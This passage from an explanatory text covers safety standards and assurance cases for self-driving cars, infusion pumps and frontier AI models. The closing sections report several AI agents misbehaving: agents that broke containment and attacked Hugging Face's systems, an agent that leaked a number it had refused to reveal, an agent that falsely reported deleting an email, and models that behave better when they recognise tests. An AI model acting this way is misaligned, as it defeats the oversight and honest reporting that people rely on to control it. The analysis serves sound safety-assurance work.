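Most real systems need all of these methods, because they combine self-checks, written rules and learned parts.

| | What engineers can prove | What they can only estimate | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-monitoring | A detected fault leads to the specified response in time, if the hardware meets its stated limits | How often parts fail, and what share of dangerous failures the checks detect | Which failures count as dangerous, and whether stopping is the right response |
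| Explicit task representation | What the program chooses for every combination of beliefs in the model | How often those beliefs are true | Whether the goals and rules describe what people want |
| Learned perception and interpretation | A few narrow properties, such as stability under tiny changes to one image | The failure rate in conditions like those of the trials | What counts as a correct answer, and which conditions to test |

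The standards that demand this evidence differ in how much of each kind they accept. In practice, the estimates often limit how much the evidence as a whole can show. If a car provably stops whenever it believes that someone is on the crossing, but it detects only 99.9 per cent of the people there, it can still drive at the one person in 1,000 it misses, and a better proof wouldn't prevent this.

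The judgements in the last column are hard to delegate because no one can count a system's errors without first knowing the right answers. The shop could test its agent on 30,000 past orders, but someone would first have to decide whether two identical lamps, bought a minute apart, were ordered by mistake or as a pair.

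## Safety standards and assurance cases

A company with proofs, failure rates and test results still has to explain how together they show that its machine is safe enough to use. Carmakers do much of this work under two international standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in the car, while ISO 21448 covers those that arise when nothing is broken but the design isn't good enough for the road.

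### Why one standard wasn't enough

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. A part malfunctions if it fails or does something its designers didn't intend. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out the hidden assumption that a car will be safe if it does exactly what its designers intended.

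The assumption is reasonable for brakes. Engineers know what brakes should do, so they can list the ways brakes might fail and reduce the risk of each. They decide how much effort a hazard deserves by rating how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could cause harm, and how easily the driver could keep control.

Under ISO 26262, engineers are expected to resolve every error they find, but this is less reasonable for software that looks for pedestrians. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within 1 metre. No current system can do this every time, and however much engineers improve the software, more testing will always turn up another miss.

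ISO 21448, published in 2022, keeps the older definition of safety and adds hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. It uses three terms that need examples:

- An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the designers asked for. If nobody required the car to slow down for bad road surfaces, it can hit a pothole at full speed and still meet every requirement.
- A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do. A neural network trained on too few pictures of people in yellow may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person.
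- A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. The network's weakness does no harm on an empty road, but it does when a worker in yellow steps out to direct traffic.

Engineers who follow ISO 21448 search for triggering conditions, improve the design or restrict where the car may drive, and repeat this until they consider the remaining risk reasonable. They keep watching for new conditions after the car goes on sale.

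Real incidents don't always fit one category. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that drove into the back of an articulated bus it was following. Its sensors had detected the rear half of the bus, but the car ignored that half and tracked only the front. Perhaps nobody had specified how to track a vehicle that bends in the middle, or perhaps the tracking software wasn't good enough. An engineer would rewrite the requirements in the first case and improve the software in the second.

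### Causes of harm and abilities of machines

The division between the standards resembles the one between self-monitoring and task representation, and they do overlap. Self-checks look for faults, which ISO 26262 covers, and many functional insufficiencies are weaknesses in how a machine represents its surroundings. But the standards classify causes of harm, while self-monitoring and task representation are things a machine can do. Either ability can go wrong in either way. (Both standards apply only to road vehicles, so the pump and rocket examples below are analogies.)

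| | In self-monitoring | In task representation |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A pump's pressure sensor sticks at a normal reading | A memory error changes the drug concentration stored in a pump |
| Functional insufficiency | Ariane 5's units shut down in flight because their specification required it | Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing outside crosswalks |

A machine can also have a functional insufficiency because it represents too little of its task. In the self-checking pump (version B), the insufficiency is the missing dose limit, and the nurse's tenfold error is the triggering condition.

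So the team that writes a car's self-checks and the team that builds its model of the road would each need both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

### Safety without a driver

Koopman and Widen argue that the definitions in both standards are too narrow for vehicles without a human driver. Besides steering, drivers decide when snow is too heavy to drive in, make way for fire engines and obey traffic law. Engineers could leave these tasks out of their definitions because a person was there to handle them.

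The argument is most convincing about operating limits. Safety arguments have traditionally covered only the conditions engineers designed the machine for, which carmakers call its operational design domain, and relied on a driver or pilot to keep it within them. Without a driver, the car has to detect when it has left those conditions, for example when heavy rain starts despite a sunny forecast, and respond sensibly.

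Some hazards are also too rare to find before release. If there were 10,000 different hazards, and a car met each one once in 100 million kilometres, it would meet one of them every 10,000 kilometres on average. A million kilometres of testing would reveal about 100 of them, and fixing those would reduce the total risk by only about 1 per cent. Koopman and Widen accept that ISO 21448 allows for improvement after release, but object that it still presumes the car is safe enough on the first day.

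They also want to count more kinds of harm. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. A robotaxi that stops because it can't handle a situation may avoid a crash but block a fire engine. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents hurt someone, but such delays put people at risk.

Their proposed definition replaces the single aim of reducing risk with a set of constraints that a system must meet. They imagine an automated driving system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If there were 1,000 deaths a year before, 200 of them pedestrians, there would now be 500, 400 of them pedestrians. The system would pass a test based on total deaths but violate a constraint on the risk to pedestrians.

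Someone or something clearly has to enforce the operating limits. The wider definition, which counts any negative effect on society as a loss, is more debatable. Under it, many complaints about robotaxis could become safety problems, and engineers would still need a way to choose between conflicting constraints. Koopman and Widen present their definitions as the start of a discussion.

### The case for a single framework

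Werling and colleagues also think the existing standards fall short for self-driving cars, partly because there are two standards instead of one. They developed a single framework for BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour while the driver looks away from the road.

When an attentive driver supervises a system that keeps a car in its lane, engineers can use ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for separate problems. No driver could counter a sudden, violent turn of the wheel, so engineers use ISO 26262 to design a steering limit that works without the car recognising anything on the road. A driver can correct a gentle drift, so engineers can use ISO 21448 to set an acceptable rate for it, such as one drift in 1,000 hours, and check that rate in road tests.

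When the driver looks away, even a gentle drift is dangerous, whether a loose cable or a faded lane marking causes it. Engineers then do similar work twice under different names and have to keep the two sets of documents consistent. Werling and colleagues warn that both may miss some problems. They also find ISO 21448 vague about how to turn an acceptable risk for the whole car into a target for each component.

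Their own method estimates the risk of each component and combines the results. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Werling and colleagues estimate their failure rates as *p*₁ = 1/1002, *p*₂ = 2/1002 and *p*₃ = 3/1002, which allows for the chance that even the first sensor will eventually miss someone. The chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is

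*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 0.000011

or about 1 in 91,000. To reach the same estimate by testing the whole car, engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many.

The reduction depends on the sensors failing independently. If one encounter in 10,000 happens in weather that makes two sensors fail at once, the failure rate rises to about 1 in 9,000, roughly ten times the estimate. Werling and colleagues state this assumption, and their full framework includes a separate analysis of failures that depend on each other.

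ISO 21448 separates faults from insufficiencies on the grounds that they need different remedies. A backup cable solves the problem of a loose one, but a second copy of a network that overlooks people in yellow will overlook them too. Werling and colleagues agree that the remedies differ but argue that much of the remaining work is the same. Their framework supported the approval of a real car, though only for slow motorway traffic, and BMW was assessing its own product.

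ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 remain separate standards for now. In mid-2026, ISO was preparing a second edition of ISO 21448 with the same two categories of insufficiency, and had sent its members a new draft of the software part of ISO 26262 for comment.

### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is an American standard that Koopman helped to write. It is meant for vehicles that drive with nobody supervising or expected to step in. The manufacturer must produce a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe for a stated use. The standard covers the vehicle's total risk as well as the risk of each hazard, and the manufacturer must keep measuring safety after release. The third edition added self-driving lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). It was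 still the latest edition in mid-2026.

UL 4600 supplements the older standards. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) considers ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient at SAE Levels 3 to 5, and recommends adding UL 4600 and a newer ISO document on automated driving.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning in cars, with more attention to training data and software tools. ISO published it in 2024 as a publicly available specification, which is less than a full international standard. Werling and colleagues use it but object that, like the two standards it adapts, it assumes engineers have already worked out how often the learned component may fail.

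### An assurance case for the self-checking pump

An assurance case starts with a top claim and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. It also states the assumptions and explains why the evidence supports the claims. An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The FDA's 2014 guidance recommends an assurance case for new infusion pumps.

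The top claim for version B might be that the pump is acceptably safe for delivering a drug at the rate a nurse enters, on a ward with trained staff. The assurance case below is much shorter than a real one.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. When nothing is broken, the pump delivers the rate entered | Measurements of flow at many rates | The syringe is the size the pump expects |
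| 2. The self-checks detect enough of the dangerous failures | Fault injection and a yearly test with a clamped tube | Parts fail on wards in the proportions the engineers used |
| 3. After detecting a fault, the pump stops or sounds an alarm in time | A proof from the worst-case timings of the software and motor | Those timings are right |
| 4. Staff enter the right rate and answer alarms | Training records and observation on wards | The ward has enough staff |

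If claims 1 to 3 hold, the pump nearly always either does what the nurse asks or stops. Claim 4 adds that the nurse asks for what the patient needs. It is the only claim that concerns the drug and the patient, and its evidence is about people.

### An assurance case for the pump that adjusts doses

Version D adjusts the dose to the patient's blood pressure. Its top claim is that the pump is acceptably safe for keeping that pressure near the target a doctor sets. Claims 1 to 3 still apply, but there are more parts to test. Claim 4 covers less because staff no longer choose each rate, though they still set the target, load the syringe and answer alarms. Three claims that only version D needs replace the dropped part of claim 4.

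| Sub-claim needed only for version D | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 5. The drug model is correct | A barcode scan of each syringe, and clinical data on how patients respond to the drug | The label matches the contents, and this patient responds like those in the data |
| 6. The pump reads the patient's state correctly | Comparison with a separate blood-pressure measurement, including when patients move | The sensor is level with the patient's heart |
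| 7. The limits hold in unforeseen cases | A proof that the software never orders more than 10 mg an hour, tests on simulated patients, and reports from hospitals after release | No patient on this pump is harmed by a dose below the limit |

Claim 5 failed in the fentanyl overdoses, where the stored concentration didn't match the syringe. The assumption behind claim 6 can also fail unnoticed. Hospitals often measure blood pressure through a fluid-filled tube that runs from an artery to a sensor beside the bed. If someone raises the bed by 20 centimetres and leaves the sensor where it was, the weight of the fluid adds about 15 millimetres of mercury to the reading, even though the sensor is working perfectly. The display then shows the target pressure of 65 while the patient's real pressure is 50, so the pump gives too little of the drug.

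Claim 7 is the hardest to support. Suppose a patient starts to bleed internally. The blood pressure drops, the pump raises the dose, and the drug narrows the blood vessels enough to bring the reading back to the target. The dose stays below 10 mg an hour and every check passes, but the patient needs blood and probably a surgeon. The proof that the dose stays below the limit is still valid, but it doesn't show that staying below the limit keeps the patient safe.

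A designer who anticipated bleeding could add an alarm for a steep rise in the pump's dose. But designers can't anticipate every hazard, so some of the evidence that the pump is safe has to be indirect, such as a wide search for hazards, alarms that don't depend on the pump's own model, and a good system for learning from accidents.

### Why better self-checks don't help

Evidence supports a claim only if we are less likely to see it when the claim is false. The pump's self-checks pass just as often after the bed goes up, so a pass is no evidence that the sensor is at the right height.

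Some invented figures show how far self-checks can support claim 6. Suppose 5 per cent of blood-pressure readings are badly wrong, 1 per cent because the sensor is faulty and 4 per cent because it is at the wrong height. The checks detect 90 per cent of the faults and never raise a false alarm. Among the readings that pass, the proportion that are badly wrong is

(0.1 × 1 + 4) / (100 − 0.9) ≈ 4.1 per cent

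With perfect checks it would be 4/99, or about 4.0 per cent. Self-monitoring therefore gives claim 6 some support, since a broken sensor is one way to misread a patient. But once the checks have lowered the figure from 5 per cent to 4.1, improving them further would help very little. To catch the remaining misreadings, the pump needs evidence that changes with the sensor's height, such as an occasional reading from a cuff on the patient's arm.

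The designers of version D have to produce evidence about work that version B leaves to the nurse. Robotaxi designers likewise have to produce evidence about the driver's work once they remove the driver. This requirement does not make version D more dangerous than version B. Patients on version B can also bleed, and their nurses can also misread a display, but claim 4 covers those risks by relying on the nurse to deal with them.

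### Safety cases for AI models

AI developers have borrowed the method in the past few years. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use it to explain why a highly capable model is safe enough to develop or release. Britain's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies. Some early outlines are based on inability, for example the claim that a model isn't capable enough to help with a serious cyberattack. Others are based on control, the claim that the safeguards would hold even if the model worked against them.

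Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, think much of this work uses the name without following the method. In their view, AI developers tend to argue that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engineers also test, but an aircraft is safe mainly because of decisions they made throughout its design. A case written only at the end can become what safety engineers call paper safety, a document that approves a decision already made.

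Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries instead that safety cases make people reason worse. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Both sides object to starting with the conclusion, so their positions are closer than they sound.

OpenAI extended the idea from releasing models to training them. In July 2026, its agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that was meant to be contained. On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI calls full safety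 cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power will be difficult.

The guidelines cover how developers train, contain and monitor the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists measures such as repairing training tasks that reward cheating, attacking the company's own test environments to find gaps, and pausing a run automatically if an alarm might otherwise come too late. It also notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment. A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the review process. A colleague who didn't help write the case writes a dissent that looks for flaws in it, the training team has to respond, and any one of the senior reviewers can veto the run. The dissent is a sensible defence against paper safety, though its author and the reviewers all work for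 the company that wants to train the model.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a further proposal by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who want every developer to prove that its safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this.

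### Evidence that a model understands its task

Containment and monitoring can limit the damage when a model misunderstands its task, but they don't show that it understands the task. An assurance case that relied on the model's understanding would need counterparts to the three claims that only version D of the pump needs.

For the drug model, the counterpart is that the model represents its task and limits as people intended them. One good test is to check the same limit with different kinds of requests. The agent Jarvis refused to reveal a social security number but then forwarded an email that contained it, so a developer who had tested only the direct request would have had misleading evidence that the limit held. If researchers can access the model's internal states, they could also test whether its representation of a limit guides its actions.

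A model must also assess its situation correctly, including which computers it has permission to use and whether an action has worked. Developers would need to compare its reports with what happened, as the owner of the agent Ash did when he found that an email Ash had reported deleting was still in his mailbox. A model may also recognise tests and behave differently in them. If a model breaks a limit in 1 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten, developers running 10,000 tests would find about 10 violations. They would estimate the rate at 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the true figure. OpenAI's guidelines ask developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set levels of recognition that block a run.

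Unforeseen cases are harder still to handle during training, because training changes the model. Monday's test results may not hold for Friday's version, so the developer would have to repeat the tests during the run and decide beforehand which results would require stopping it.

A developer could try to avoid all three claims by arguing that containment is strong enough regardless of what the model understands. This argument is legitimate and may be the better one for a training run, since a model that can't reach the outside world can do little harm there by misreading its task. But it depends on the containment holding against a model that is becoming more capable, and in July the containment failed. The argument also stops working at release, when people give the model permission to act for them. Containment would not have protected the brother's lamp order, because the shop's agent was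 allowed to cancel orders.
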